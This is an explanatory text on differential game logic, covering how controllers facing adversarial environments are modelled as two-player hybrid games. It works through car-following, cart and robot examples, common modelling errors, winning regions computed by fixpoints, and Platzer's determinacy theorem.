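# Differential game logic for controllers facing adversarial environments

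## Controllers, environments and games on hybrid systems

Differential game logic (dGL) is a formal language and proof system for situations in which a computer controls something physical while another party, making its own choices, may work against it. For example, a car's cruise control has to cope with other drivers, and a warehouse robot with people who walk into the aisle. The logic treats such a situation as a game between two players, traditionally called Angel and Demon. Here Angel is the controller, and Demon is the environment, meaning everything the controller does not command. A proof in dGL establishes that the controller has a strategy that achieves its goal whatever the environment does. In *Differential Game Logic*, André Platzer (2014) built the logic by adding one operator, which passes control to the other player, to differential dynamic logic (dL), an older logic for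 systems without an opponent.

### Computers that steer physical things

A digital controller works in steps. It reads its sensors, computes, sets an actuator such as a brake or a throttle, and does nothing more until the next reading. The physical motion carries on in the meantime. For a car on a straight road with position x, velocity v and acceleration a, Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Differential Equations & Domains*, writes the motion as

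x′ = v, v′ = a

where the prime stands for the rate of change over time. Position changes at the rate v, and velocity changes at the rate a. These are differential equations. They give only the direction of change at each instant, but together with a starting point they determine the whole path: a car that starts at x₀ with velocity v₀ and keeps a constant acceleration is at x₀ + v₀t + at²/2 after t seconds.

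When the controller orders braking, the acceleration a jumps from 0 to −5 in one step, and the velocity v then falls smoothly. A hybrid system is one whose state changes both in discrete steps and by continuous motion. Its state consists of the current values of all its variables, here x, v and a.

Whether the car is safe depends on how the controller's decisions interact with the car's motion. Suppose the car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. The controller makes a decision every tenth of a second. If it brakes at 41 metres from the wall, the car stops in time. If it instead holds its speed until the next decision, the car travels 2 metres, leaving only 39 metres to stop, and a crash more than three seconds away is already unavoidable. A model represents the gap between decisions by attaching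 a condition to the differential equation, for instance that a clock has not passed 0.1 seconds. The modelled motion must be interrupted before the condition fails, and then the controller's program runs.

### Choices that a model leaves open

Few models specify every decision. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Choice & Control*, develops a robot controller that may accelerate only if it is more than 5 units from an obstacle, but may brake at any distance. When both options are available, the model leaves open which one the robot takes. Such a choice is called "nondeterministic", and it involves no probabilities. Models with random choices are a separate class, which Butte (2026), in *Three-player Differential Game Logic*, counts as games with one and a half players, the half player being chance. The number of times the robot repeats its control loop and the time it spends in motion before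 each new decision are also nondeterministic.

One reason to leave choices open in a model is that a single safety proof can then cover many controllers. A real controller might also weigh battery use or the smoothness of the ride, which the model can ignore. If every run of the looser model is safe, then so is every controller that sticks to the model's options. The other reason is that, as Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, it is hard to know what the car in front will do and when, so the model has to allow for everything it might do.

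A plain hybrid system cannot mark which player makes each choice. In dL one can ask whether all ways of resolving the choices end well, or whether some way does. As Platzer (2013) explains in *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems & Games*, open choices make the "all" question uniformly harder and the "some" question uniformly easier. A car in traffic needs a mixture of the two. It needs some choice of brake and throttle that works for all choices of the driver ahead, then another such choice in response to what that driver does, and so on. One can nest the two questions in dL only to a fixed depth, but a drive has no fixed number of decisions.

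### A good reply or a single plan

The order of "some" and "all" can decide who wins. In *Hybrid Systems & Games*, Platzer gives the example of two parties pushing a cart on a track at the same time. The controller contributes an acceleration a of 2 or −2, the environment contributes d, also 2 or −2, and the cart accelerates at a + d. Each round of motion lasts at most one second, and here the controller decides how long. The cart starts at rest at the origin, and the controller's goal is to get it at least 10 metres away in either direction.

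If the environment must choose its push first, the controller can always do this. In the first round it pushes the same way as the environment. The acceleration is 4 in that direction, so after one second the cart has moved 2 metres and is travelling at 4 metres per second. From then on the controller pushes in the direction of travel. The environment can cancel that push but cannot overpower it, so the cart never slows down and reaches the 10-metre mark within three seconds of the start.

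If the controller commits first, the environment answers every push with the opposite one, so the acceleration is always zero and the cart never moves. The physics and the strength of the two parties are the same as before. The controller has a good reply to each push by the environment, but no single push that is good against everything the environment might do.

For some goals, the controller can follow a fixed plan regardless of what the environment does. If the goal is only to keep the cart from rolling left of the origin, for example, the controller can push right in every round. Such a plan is useful because it doesn't require sensing the environment's move, but many goals can't be guaranteed this way.

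### Strategies, winning regions and the rules of play

*Logic and Games*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a strategy as a set of rules that fixes a player's choice on each of that player's turns. A winning strategy is one that lets the player win whatever the opponent does. A designer who has a winning strategy has therefore settled on a rule in advance, but the rule may consist of replies, such as "match the environment's push while the cart stands still, then push in the direction of travel." In general, a rule could depend on the entire history of play, but Platzer shows that in dGL games the current state, the rest of the game and the goal are enough to determine the player's choices.

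The winning region of a player is the set of states from which that player has a winning strategy. For example, a car travels at 20 metres per second behind a car at 10, and neither can brake harder than 5 metres per second squared or reverse. If both brake fully, the lead car stops after 10 metres and the follower after 40, so the follower needs a gap of more than 30 metres. Ignoring the delay between decisions, a follower at speed v behind a slower car at speed u needs a gap of more than (v² − u²)/10. If the lead car is at least as fast as the follower, any positive gap is enough. These combinations of gap and speeds make up the follower's winning region. The follower can speed up or slow down freely as long as it stays in this region. If it leaves, safety depends on the lead driver not braking hard.

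The games of dGL follow three conventions from game theory. They are zero-sum, which means that one player's win is the other's loss. There are no draws, and a player who has to move but has no legal move loses on the spot. They are also sequential: the players take turns, each choosing in view of what has happened so far. (An extension in *Differential Hybrid Games* (2015) lets the players give input during the motion itself.)

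Finally, they are games of perfect information, in which both players know the state and all earlier moves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why this matters with a small game. One player picks 0 or 1. The other then picks 0 or 1 without seeing the first number, and wins if the two match. Neither player has a winning strategy, because whichever number a player picks, the other player's choice could make it lose. If the second player can see the first number, they can always win by copying it. A controller whose sensors miss the environment's move is like the player who cannot see the first number, so it cannot use a strategy that depends on seeing that move.

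### Staying safe and reaching a target

The cart had two sorts of goal. Never rolling left of the origin is a safety goal, which requires the controller to keep the system out of certain states the whole time. Getting 10 metres away is a reachability goal, which the controller meets by arriving once. If one player has the goal of reaching a set of states, the opponent has the safety goal of keeping the play out of that set. According to *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019), the distinction between safety and reachability goals matters only where a play can go on forever.

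Plays in dGL always end, though there is no limit on how long they take, and the winner depends on the final state. If the environment decides when to stop, the controller must stay safe, because it has to be in a good state at every moment when the environment might stop. If the controller decides, it only has to reach a good state once. A modeller who confuses the two can prove something true but useless. For example, if the cart starts right of the origin, the goal is to end right of the origin, and the controller chooses the number of rounds, then the controller wins by playing none. Platzer lists this formula among the examples for the cart, with the remark "boring by skip".

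### True and analytic competition

In RoboCup, two teams of robots play soccer, and each tries to stop the other from scoring. Platzer calls this true competition. In analytic competition, the designer assumes an opponent for the sake of a worst-case analysis. Platzer's example is WALL·E, a trash-collecting robot that meets another robot, EVE. If WALL·E's designer knows neither EVE's program nor her goal, the only safe assumption is that she might do anything within her physical capabilities, even though she may be harmless. A lab exercise in Platzer's course has the same structure. Students program a robot that must not collide with a "roguebot" under someone else's control. The roguebot may well be trying to stay safe too, but if the student's robot causes a crash by choosing an action that was bad for the roguebot, the student's design is at fault.

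The mathematics is the same whether the opponent is real or only assumed, but the results mean different things. A strategy that wins against every behaviour in the model also works against a friendly agent, provided the model includes that agent's behaviour. If the lead car in the example above can brake at 8 instead of 5, the follower needs almost 34 metres and the 30-metre guarantee no longer holds. If no winning strategy exists, that is a good reason to expect defeat against a real and capable opponent. When the opposition is only assumed, it means that the controller needs some cooperation from the other agent, which it will usually get in traffic. For this reason, Butte argues that zero-sum assumptions are overly conservative when players share safety objectives and differ only in their other goals.

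### Controllers that come from training

The controllers so far have been a few lines long, and a reader can find the line that forbids accelerating near an obstacle. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error against a numerical reward, often produces a neural network instead. The network chooses each action through a calculation with thousands or millions of fitted numbers, so no single line states such a rule. Test drives cover only the situations that arose during them, and they are even less informative when other agents react to the controller. Drivers who notice that a certain kind of car always yields may start cutting in front of it, so records of how they behaved around earlier cars may be a poor guide to how they will behave around this one.

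A game model avoids both difficulties. It needs no prediction of the other drivers, only a limit on what they can do. It also needs no account of the network's reasoning, because the network's output can be treated as another open choice. A proof establishes which actions keep the car safe, and a small program checks each proposed action against that result while the car is running. Platzer describes work of this kind, for hybrid systems without an opponent, as wrapping reinforcement learning in a verified safety sandbox. However, the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the physics and the other agents.

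Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a controller wins in this sense. Theorems about all hybrid games establish whether one player always has a winning strategy and what a proof system can prove in principle, but not who wins in a given model. A proof about a particular model shows who wins in it, and a constructive proof, as in *Constructive Hybrid Games* (2020), also provides a way to compute the controller's moves. Computed winning regions, approximate or exact, show the states from which the controller can win. Benchmarks show how much of the work can be automated, at least on the problems in the test set. *CESAR* (2023) and *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (2025) concern the automatic construction of safe control policies, and *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses large language models for proving and synthesis. Experiments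 are needed to test whether a trained controller still does its job when a checker monitors it. Only studies of behaviour can show whether real drivers, pilots and robots keep to the moves that the model allows.

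## Writing a control problem as a game: who makes which choice

Before proving that a controller wins, we write the game in dGL as a short program that contains every choice and marks the player who makes it. The program α fixes only the rules, and a formula around it adds the goal. ⟨α⟩φ means that Angel has a winning strategy in α to end in a state where φ is true, and [α]φ means that Demon has such a strategy. Both formulas refer to the same game, and the same player makes each choice in both. Platzer notes that a player can lose early by breaking a rule but cannot win early, for example by reaching φ halfway through.

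### The moves and their owners

Two constructs involve no choice. The assignment `x := e` sets x to the value of e at once, and the sequence `α; β` plays α and then, if neither player has lost, β. Every other basic construct belongs to one of the players. The symbols `⊗` and `!` for Demon's moves come from *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*.

| Construct | Angel's form | Demon's form | What the owner decides | When the owner loses on the spot |
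|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice of a number | `x := *` | `x := ⊗` | Any real value for x | Never |
| Test | `?Q` | `!Q` | Nothing | If Q is false |
| Differential equation | `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | `{x′ = f(x) & Q}ᵈ` | How long the motion runs while Q stays true | If Q is false at the start |
| Choice | `α ∪ β` | `α ∩ β` | Which of the two games to play | Never at the choice itself |
| Repetition | `α*` | `α×` | Before each round, whether to play it or stop | Never at the choice itself |

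When a player passes a test, play continues rather than ending in a win. The player who controls a repetition may stop before the first round but must eventually stop, and neither player may let a differential equation run forever.

These combine to form larger constructs. Platzer writes "if Q then α else β" as `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`. Angel formally has a choice here, but one branch begins with a test that she would fail, so she has to take the other. Even the free choice of a number, `x := *`, is an abbreviation for `x′ = 1; x′ = −1`, in which Angel lets x rise and then fall, each for as long as she likes, so she can reach any value.

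Applying the dual operator to Angel's column gives Demon's. In `αᵈ`, Demon makes the choices that Angel makes in `α`, and Angel makes the choices that Demon makes in `α`. Platzer (2013), in *Lecture Notes on Hybrid Systems & Games*, compares this to turning a chessboard by 180 degrees in the middle of a game. The player who loses when a test fails also changes, so `!Q` is `(?Q)ᵈ`. The goal stays the same because it is outside the program.

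Demon's choice `α ∩ β` is short for `(αᵈ ∪ βᵈ)ᵈ`. The outer dual gives Demon the choice between the two games. It also swaps the players inside α and β, and the inner duals swap them back. Similarly, `α×` is short for `((αᵈ)*)ᵈ`. An assignment is its own dual because it involves no choice.

### A follower car and a leader

Suppose one car follows another at a gap of g metres. In each round, Angel picks the follower's speed u, between 0 and 15 m/s, and then Demon picks the leader's speed w, between 0 and 10 m/s. The gap then changes at the rate w − u for a time that Demon chooses, up to T = 0.5 seconds. Demon then decides whether to play another round. Angel wins if g ≥ 0 at the end. For simplicity, both cars change speed instantly, so there is no braking distance.

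```
g ≥ 0 → ⟨( u := *; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 15);
           w := ⊗; !(0 ≤ w ≤ 10);
           t := 0; {g′ = w − u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 0.5}ᵈ )×⟩ g ≥ 0
```

The usual way to write a choice from a range is as a free choice followed by a test. Angel could pick u = 20, but she would fail the test and lose. The variable t is a clock, and the condition t ≤ 0.5 prevents Demon from running the motion past t = 0.5.

Demon's strongest move is to stop the leader dead and let the full half second pass, which shrinks the gap by uT. Angel is therefore safe exactly when u ≤ g/T. At a gap of 5 metres she may drive at up to 10 m/s, and at 7.5 metres or more she may drive at any speed available to her. If she exceeds the limit, Demon's move ends the game with the cars overlapping. If she keeps to it, the gap is still at least zero after the round, and she can always choose u = 0 in the next one. So she wins from every gap g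 ≥ 0, as a later section proves formally.

### Who controls time and repetition

The formula refers only to the gap at the end of the game, but Demon decides when the game ends, so Angel has to avoid a collision in every round.

Demon also controls the clock, so the cars must not overlap at any moment during a round. This makes little difference here because the gap changes at a constant rate within a round, so if it is at least zero at the start and end, it is at least zero in between. In a model with acceleration, the cars could overlap in the middle of a round and be apart again by the end, and Demon would then stop the clock during the overlap.

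The game becomes trivial if Angel makes either of these choices. If she controls repetition, she can win by playing no rounds, as in the cart example. If she controls only the clock, she can make every round last zero seconds. Neither car then moves, so she can choose 15 m/s even right behind the leader's bumper.

Some controllers do decide when to act, though. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* includes a train that must stay short of a point e. Angel runs the motion and may interrupt it at any moment to switch between accelerating and braking. To prevent her from winning by interrupting endlessly, she must pass the test `?t ≥ 1` before each round ends, which requires at least one unit of time to pass. The goal in this formula is just "true" because the safety condition is inside the differential equation, which Angel may run only while the train is short of e. She can therefore let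 the required time pass only by keeping the train there.

In the follower game, Demon can wait for at most half a second. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* has an example with no such limit. Angel plays a forest department that has to keep a predator and a prey population above minimum levels and can only add animals. Funding is unpredictable, so Demon decides how long Angel waits before each chance to add some. Angel wins by raising both populations to the levels at which neither changes, so that the length of the wait no longer matters. This strategy works only if neither population starts above those levels, because Angel can't remove animals.

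### Who moves first

In the follower game, Angel commits to a speed before she knows the leader's. Now suppose that Demon picks w first:

```
w := ⊗; !(0 ≤ w ≤ 10); u := *; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 15)
```

After half a second the gap is g + (w − u)T, so Angel may pick any u up to w + g/T, within her maximum of 15 m/s. At a gap of 2 metres behind a leader doing 10 m/s, she may drive at up to 14 m/s. If she moves first instead, the limit at that gap is 4 m/s, because the leader might stop.

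Angel wins both versions from every gap g ≥ 0 because she can always stand still, so the order of moves changes only how fast she may drive. With a stricter goal, the order also changes who wins. Suppose the cars form a convoy and the gap must stay between 0 and 4 metres. If Angel sees w first, she sets u = w and the gap never changes. If she moves first, the gap after one round can vary by 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres depending on Demon's speed, which is more than the 4-metre range allows. Whatever speed she picks, he can push the gap below 0 or above 4, so she loses from every starting gap.

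The order of moves represents what information the controller has when it chooses. When Angel moves first, T works like a reaction time, because she may have to keep her speed for up to T after choosing it without knowing what the leader would do. If T were 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5, a gap of 1 metre would allow a speed of 10 m/s instead of 2. In a highway model in *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, the leader chooses its acceleration first, so a follower that is behind the leader and no faster can stay safe by copying each acceleration. On a real road, this would require a sensor or radio link that reports the leader's braking without delay.

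dGL does not include simultaneous moves, which Platzer equates with taking turns without seeing the other player's choice. A cautious modeller can still let Angel move first, because if she wins when Demon can see her choice, she also wins when he cannot.

### Disturbances and faulty sensors

Demon chooses the disturbance, and a test limits its size. Suppose the follower's true speed may be up to 10 per cent above or below the speed it aims for. The model then includes the line `d := ⊗; !(−0.1 ≤ d ≤ 0.1)`, and the gap changes at the rate w − (1 + d)u. Angel must allow for the follower going 10 per cent faster than intended, so her speed limit at a gap of 5 metres falls from 10 m/s to about 9.1 m/s.

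The form of the disturbance matters as much as its size. If the error is instead up to 1 m/s at any speed, with the gap changing at w − u − d, Angel loses from every gap. Demon stops the leader and pushes the follower forward at 1 m/s even when Angel chooses zero speed for it. The gap then shrinks by half a metre per round, and Demon can play as many rounds as he needs. This game describes a car whose brakes cannot hold it still, which is probably not what the modeller intended.

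Demon can also represent a person who means no harm. In a surgical robot model from *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis*, the surgeon pushes on a tool, and the robot damps the force to keep the tool inside a boundary. Demon, as the surgeon, can change the force at any rate. Angel then chooses the robot's damping factor, which must be zero or more. A factor of zero freezes the tool, so Angel can always keep it from crossing the boundary if it starts inside or on the boundary.

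In all these examples, the disturbance stays constant until the next round. A modeller who wants it to vary during the motion needs the extension in *Differential Hybrid Games*, which gives players input inside the differential equation. This would change nothing for the follower car, because a leader that stands still for the whole half second is already the worst case.

Sensor error is harder to model, because both players in dGL see the whole state. If Demon chooses a measured gap m within half a metre of the true gap g, and Angel then chooses u, her strategy can still use g and ignore m. Letting Demon choose the true gap after Angel's move, within half a metre of m, works for one round. When the game repeats, though, he can use that choice to shift the cars closer together in every round without anyone driving, and Angel loses even if she stands still.

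The designer can instead write the controller's rule in terms of m alone. The true gap is at least m − 0.5 metres, so a safe rule is u = 2(m − 0.5), limited to the range from 0 to 15. At a measured gap of 5 metres, the follower drives at 9 m/s. A proof for this rule cannot rely on information that the car does not have, but the designer has to find the rule before starting the proof.

### A third party: WALL·E and EVE

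A control problem often has more than two parties. In Platzer's model of WALL·E and EVE, two robots move along a line, with EVE as Angel and WALL·E as Demon. In each round, WALL·E picks an acceleration of 1 or −1, and then EVE picks hers from the same two values. They move for up to one unit of time, and WALL·E decides whether there is another round. EVE wants to end up within distance 1 of WALL·E, who wants to end up farther away.

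Neither robot decides how long a round lasts. That is up to the outside world, a third party with no goal of its own, but a two-player game has to give the choice to somebody. EVE has no reason to think that time will be on her side, so when she looks for a strategy she assigns the clock to WALL·E:

```
⟨( t := 0; (a := 1 ∩ a := −1); (b := 1 ∪ b := −1);
   {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = z, z′ = b, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1}ᵈ )×⟩ (x − y)² ≤ 1
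```

In this formula x, v and a are WALL·E's position, velocity and acceleration, and y, z and b are EVE's. When WALL·E looks for a strategy, he makes the opposite assumption. He removes the dual from the differential equation, which gives the clock to EVE, and asks whether Demon can win:

```
[( t := 0; (a := 1 ∩ a := −1); (b := 1 ∪ b := −1);
   {x′ = v, v′ = a, y′ = z, z′ = b, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 1} )×] (x − y)² > 1
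```

In states where neither formula is true, neither robot can force a win, and the outcome depends on what the outside world does. Platzer calls this a draw.

In Platzer's version, the robots start within distance 1 of each other and at the same velocity. EVE then wins by copying WALL·E's every acceleration, which keeps the distance constant. Without this starting condition, there are states of all three kinds. For example, if the robots are more than 1 apart, WALL·E wins by ending the game at once.

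If WALL·E and EVE are within distance 1 at different velocities, the game is a draw. When WALL·E controls the clock, he gets away by continually accelerating in the direction he is moving relative to EVE, who can match his acceleration but never catch up. EVE can prevent this if she controls the clock, by letting no time pass. These draws depend on rounds of zero length, as the trivial follower game did. If every round had a minimum length, WALL·E would get away no matter who controlled the clock.

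The same device works for other third parties. In Butte's logic, each of three players makes their own choices, and any player may team up with any other. In Butte's example, a car driver and a motorcyclist are both out of petrol at a filling station with only 5 litres left, just enough for one of them. The driver can be sure of getting the petrol by teaming up with the attendant, but not by acting alone. Butte proves that once the coalition is fixed, the game reduces to one in dGL, where Angel makes the coalition members' choices and Demon makes everyone else's.

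### When a game is not needed

Suppose the designer of the follower car has already settled on a rule: any speed from 0 to 15 m/s with 0.5u ≤ g. There is no strategy left to find. What remains is to check that every speed allowed by the rule is safe against everything the leader might do, and dL is enough for that:

```
g ≥ 0 → [( u := *; ?(0 ≤ u ≤ 15 ∧ 0.5u ≤ g);
           w := *; ?(0 ≤ w ≤ 10);
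           t := 0; {g′ = w − u, t′ = 1 & t ≤ 0.5} )*] g ≥ 0
```

dL has no players, and the square brackets mean that g ≥ 0 holds after every run. A proof of this formula covers every leader in the model and every controller that keeps to the rule. Platzer sets an exercise to show that formulas without the dual operator mean the same in dL and dGL. One such formula is `[(x := 0 ∪ x := 1); ?x = 0] x = 0`. It is true in both logics, because the run that sets x to 1 fails the test and so does not count in dL, while in dGL Angel loses if she sets x to 1.

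But because failed runs don't count, a rule that allows no action also passes the check. Suppose the designer adds a minimum speed of 5 m/s. The dL formula remains true, but at a gap of 2 metres the rule now requires a speed of at least 5 m/s and at most 4 m/s, so the controller has no permitted speed while the car is still rolling. In the game, Angel would lose at her test. Demon can always force this by stopping the leader and continuing the game, so the game formula is false from every starting gap. Unlike the dL proof, a proof of the game formula shows that there is always a permitted action that wins.

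For the original rule, one can check this by hand, since u = 0 is allowed at every gap g ≥ 0. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* puts both parts into one formula. Once the permitted actions are fixed, Demon also makes the controller's choices and may pick any action the rule permits. Before each of these choices, Angel must pass a test that at least one permitted action exists. If P(u) denotes the rule, the follower's move becomes `?(∃u P(u)); u := ⊗; !P(u)`. If Angel wins this game, any controller that follows the rule is safe and never runs out of permitted actions.

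### Two modelling errors

One common error lets a player win because the other has no legal move. Solid cars cannot overlap, so a modeller might add g ≥ 0 to the condition on the differential equation. But Demon controls that equation, so he must now stop the clock before a collision, and Angel can drive into the leader at 15 m/s and still win. Suppose the model also requires each round to last the full half second, by adding `!(t = 0.5)` after the motion. At a gap of zero, Angel chooses 15 m/s, Demon cannot let any time pass, and he loses immediately. A similar condition did no harm in the train model because Angel controlled the differential equation, so she was the one who got stuck.

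A single wrong symbol can have the same effect. With `u := *; !(0 ≤ u ≤ 15)`, Angel picks 16 and Demon fails the test. The reverse mistake, `w := ⊗; ?(0 ≤ w ≤ 10)`, lets Demon pick 11 and Angel fail. This mistake is less dangerous because the proof will fail and the modeller will look for the reason. Errors in Angel's favour make the proof easier, so they are more likely to go unnoticed.

One way to look for them is to check whether Angel can win a single round with the goal "false". No state satisfies that goal, so she can win only if Demon gets stuck, which never happens in a sound model of the follower car. This test does not detect the version in which Demon can still stop the clock at zero. To find that version, it helps to replace Angel's choice with a reckless one, such as `u := 15` at a gap of zero, and check whether she still wins.

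The other error is to give a choice to the wrong player. If the modeller writes `w := *; ?(0 ≤ w ≤ 10)`, Angel picks the leader's speed as well as her own. In the original follower game the formula is true either way, so the modeller can prove it without noticing the error. In the convoy game, Angel moves first and should lose from every gap, but with this error she wins by picking some speed up to 10 m/s for herself and then the same speed for the leader. The proof that she wins is correct, but it applies to a game in which she controls both cars.

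## Why one player always has a winning strategy: winning regions and determinacy

From every state of a hybrid game, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy, a property called determinacy. So if no controller wins, the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller the model allows. Describing that strategy proves to a designer that there is no winning controller to find. In the convoy game, for instance, it is enough to give Demon's reply to each speed that Angel might pick.

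Some familiar games, such as chess, may not give either player a winning strategy, because perfect play by both sides might lead to a draw. Platzer proves that hybrid games are determined, meaning that one player always has a winning strategy. The proof uses the formal semantics of dGL formulas, which gives the rules for calculating winning regions.

### Working backward from the goal

For a set of states X, let A(α, X) be the set of states from which Angel can force the game α to end in X, and let D(α, X) be the set from which Demon can. If X is the set of states where φ is true, then ⟨α⟩φ is true exactly in the states in A(α, X), and [α]φ is true exactly in those in D(α, X).

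The table gives the rules for both players. Platzer's *Game Proofs & Separations* lists them with ς and δ in place of A and D. Xᶜ is the set of states outside X, Z ⊆ X means Z lies inside X, and Q also stands for the set of states where condition Q is true.

| Game | Angel's region A | Demon's region D |
|---|---|---|
| `x := e` | States that land in X when x changes to e | The same |
| `?Q` | Q ∩ X | Qᶜ ∪ X |
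| `{x′ = f(x) & Q}` | States from which some duration, with Q true throughout, ends in X | States from which every such duration ends in X |
| `α ∪ β` | A(α, X) ∪ A(β, X) | D(α, X) ∩ D(β, X) |
| `α; β` | A(α, A(β, X)) | D(α, D(β, X)) |
| `α*` | The smallest Z with X ∪ A(α, Z) ⊆ Z | The largest Z with Z ⊆ X ∩ D(α, Z) |
| `αᵈ` | A(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ | D(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ |

Angel chooses which game to play in `α ∪ β`, so she wins wherever she can win either one, while Demon wins only where he can win both. Angel loses the test `?Q` if Q is false, so Demon wins there as well as wherever his goal already holds. In `α; β`, the states from which a player can win β become that player's goal for α, so the calculation runs backward from the end of the game.

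In `αᵈ` the players swap roles, so Demon can force an ending outside X from the states in A(α, Xᶜ), and Angel wins from all the others. Combining this rule with the one for `∪` gives Angel's region for `α ∩ β`, which is A(α, X) ∩ A(β, X) because Demon chooses which game is played and Angel must be able to win either one.

To find the states from which Angel can win one round of the follower game with the goal g ≥ 0, we work backward from the last move. In that move, Demon lets the gap g change at the rate w − u for up to half a second, so Angel needs g + (w − u)t ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to 0.5. Demon picks w just before this, and the worst choice for Angel is w = 0, which leaves the condition g ≥ 0.5u. Angel picks u before Demon picks w, and if g ≥ 0 she can meet the condition with u = 0. So she can win the round exactly when it starts with g ≥ 0.

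Two games are interchangeable if their winning regions agree for every goal. Platzer uses this to remove the condition Q from differential equations. Angel first runs the motion for as long as she likes. Demon then copies the state and runs the copy backward in time, for no longer than she ran forward, and Angel loses if he stops at a point where Q is false. Demon can expose any violation this way, so games can express the condition without a separate construct. In dL, which has no opponent to check for violations, such conditions remain a basic construct.

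### Repetition and the filibuster game

The rule for repetition is harder to state because the region for `α*` depends on itself. Angel can win from a state if it is in X, or if she can play a round of α and land in a state from which she can win. Her winning region Z must therefore satisfy Z = X ∪ A(α, Z). A set that satisfies this equation is called a fixpoint because the operation on the right leaves it unchanged, and there can be several such sets.

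Platzer's "filibuster" game shows which one to take:

```
⟨(x := 0 ∩ x := 1)*⟩ x = 0
```

Before each round, Angel decides whether to play it or stop, and she wins if x = 0 when she stops. In each round, Demon sets x to 0 or 1. Suppose x starts at 1. Angel loses if she stops, so she plays a round, and Demon sets x to 1 again. If this could go on forever, neither player could force a win, because Angel would never have to stop and Demon would never have to choose 0. But in dGL Angel must eventually stop, so Demon can win by always choosing 1. If x starts at 0, Angel can win by stopping before the first round.

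The equation for this game has exactly two solutions, {0} and the set of all real numbers. This is because Angel can force a round to end in Z only if Z contains both 0 and 1, and then she can do so from every state. The smaller solution is correct, because the larger one would count an endless play as a win for Angel.

The rule for Angel's repetition therefore takes the smallest solution, called the least fixpoint. This excludes states that count as winning only because Angel can move from them to other states that count as winning for the same reason. She could keep making such moves forever without reaching the goal.

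The same circular reasoning is sound for Demon. He wants x ≠ 0 whenever Angel stops, so he only needs to be able to reach another good state from every good state. He never has to make progress, because Angel has to stop at some point. His winning region is the largest solution, or greatest fixpoint, which here contains every state except x = 0.

When Demon controls the repetition, Angel's winning region for `α×` is the largest set Z with Z ⊆ X ∩ A(α, Z). The one-round calculation showed that the set g ≥ 0 meets this condition in the follower game, so Angel wins from every gap g ≥ 0.

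We can find such a region without guessing it by starting with all of X and repeatedly removing the states from which Angel cannot stay in the remaining set for another round. In the version of the follower car whose speed error can be 1 m/s even at standstill, Angel must start a round with a gap of at least c + 0.5 to finish it with a gap of at least c. The candidate region therefore shrinks from g ≥ 0 to g ≥ 0.5, then to g ≥ 1, and so on. Every gap is eventually removed, so the winning region is empty.

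### Why every motion must end

The rule that no motion may run forever also affects who wins. Platzer's example is

```
⟨({x′ = 1}ᵈ; x := 0)*⟩ x = 0
```

In each round, Demon lets x grow for any finite time he chooses, and then x becomes 0. Angel wins by playing one round and stopping. If Demon could choose an infinite duration, x would never be reset to 0. Angel would then have no winning strategy when x ≠ 0 at the start, and Demon could only postpone his defeat. Because durations must be finite, Angel wins, though she cannot predict when.

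The rules also exclude Zeno strategies, in which a player fits infinitely many rounds into a finite amount of time by making each round shorter than the last.

These rules matter little for safety goals, since a collision happens after a finite time if it happens at all. They matter more for reachability goals. Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross an aisle, and Demon plays a worker who may block it for as long as he likes. In dGL he eventually has to stop blocking, so the robot wins. But a real worker might leave a pallet in the aisle for the rest of the day, so this win doesn't guarantee arrival by a deadline. For that, the modeller has to limit Demon's time explicitly, as the condition t ≤ 0.5 does in the follower game.

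### The determinacy theorem and its proof

Platzer's Theorem 3.1 states that the following formula is true in every state, for every game α and goal φ:

```
¬⟨α⟩¬φ ↔ [α]φ
```

Demon can force φ exactly when Angel cannot force ¬φ. One direction of this equivalence means that at least one player has a winning strategy, and the other means that they cannot both have one. The equivalence later serves as an axiom in the proof system.

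The theorem concerns a single game in which the players have opposite goals. The draws between WALL·E and EVE do not contradict it, because different players control the clock in that example's two formulas, so the formulas describe two different games.

In terms of winning regions, the theorem is that D(α, X) = A(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ for every set X. Platzer proves it by induction on the structure of the game. He checks it for the basic moves, then shows that it holds for a game whenever it holds for the game's parts. The assumption about the parts has to cover every goal set, because the proof for one goal set uses the assumption for others.

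An assignment involves no choice, so the two sides agree. For a differential equation, the claim is that no permitted duration ends outside X exactly if every permitted duration ends in X. For a choice, the calculation is

```
A(α ∪ β, Xᶜ)ᶜ = (A(α, Xᶜ) ∪ A(β, Xᶜ))ᶜ
              = A(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ ∩ A(β, Xᶜ)ᶜ
              = D(α, X) ∩ D(β, X)
              = D(α ∪ β, X)
```

The second line follows because a state outside a union is outside both of its parts. The third follows from the assumption applied to α and β.

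For the dual, Angel's rule gives A(αᵈ, Xᶜ) = A(α, X)ᶜ, so

```
A(αᵈ, Xᶜ)ᶜ = A(α, X) = D(α, Xᶜ)ᶜ = D(αᵈ, X)
```

The middle step applies the assumption to α with the goal Xᶜ instead of X.

The case of repetition shows how the least and greatest fixpoints fit together. Angel's region A(α*, Xᶜ) is the intersection of all sets Z that satisfy two conditions:

```
Xᶜ ⊆ Z   and   A(α, Z) ⊆ Z
```

Let W be the complement of Z. The first condition then becomes W ⊆ X, and the second becomes W ⊆ A(α, Wᶜ)ᶜ. By assumption, A(α, Wᶜ)ᶜ equals D(α, W), so together the conditions require W ⊆ X ∩ D(α, W), the condition in Demon's rule. The complement of the intersection of all the sets Z is the union of all the sets W, which is D(α*, X). So wherever Angel cannot reach her goal, Demon can keep her from it however many times she repeats α.

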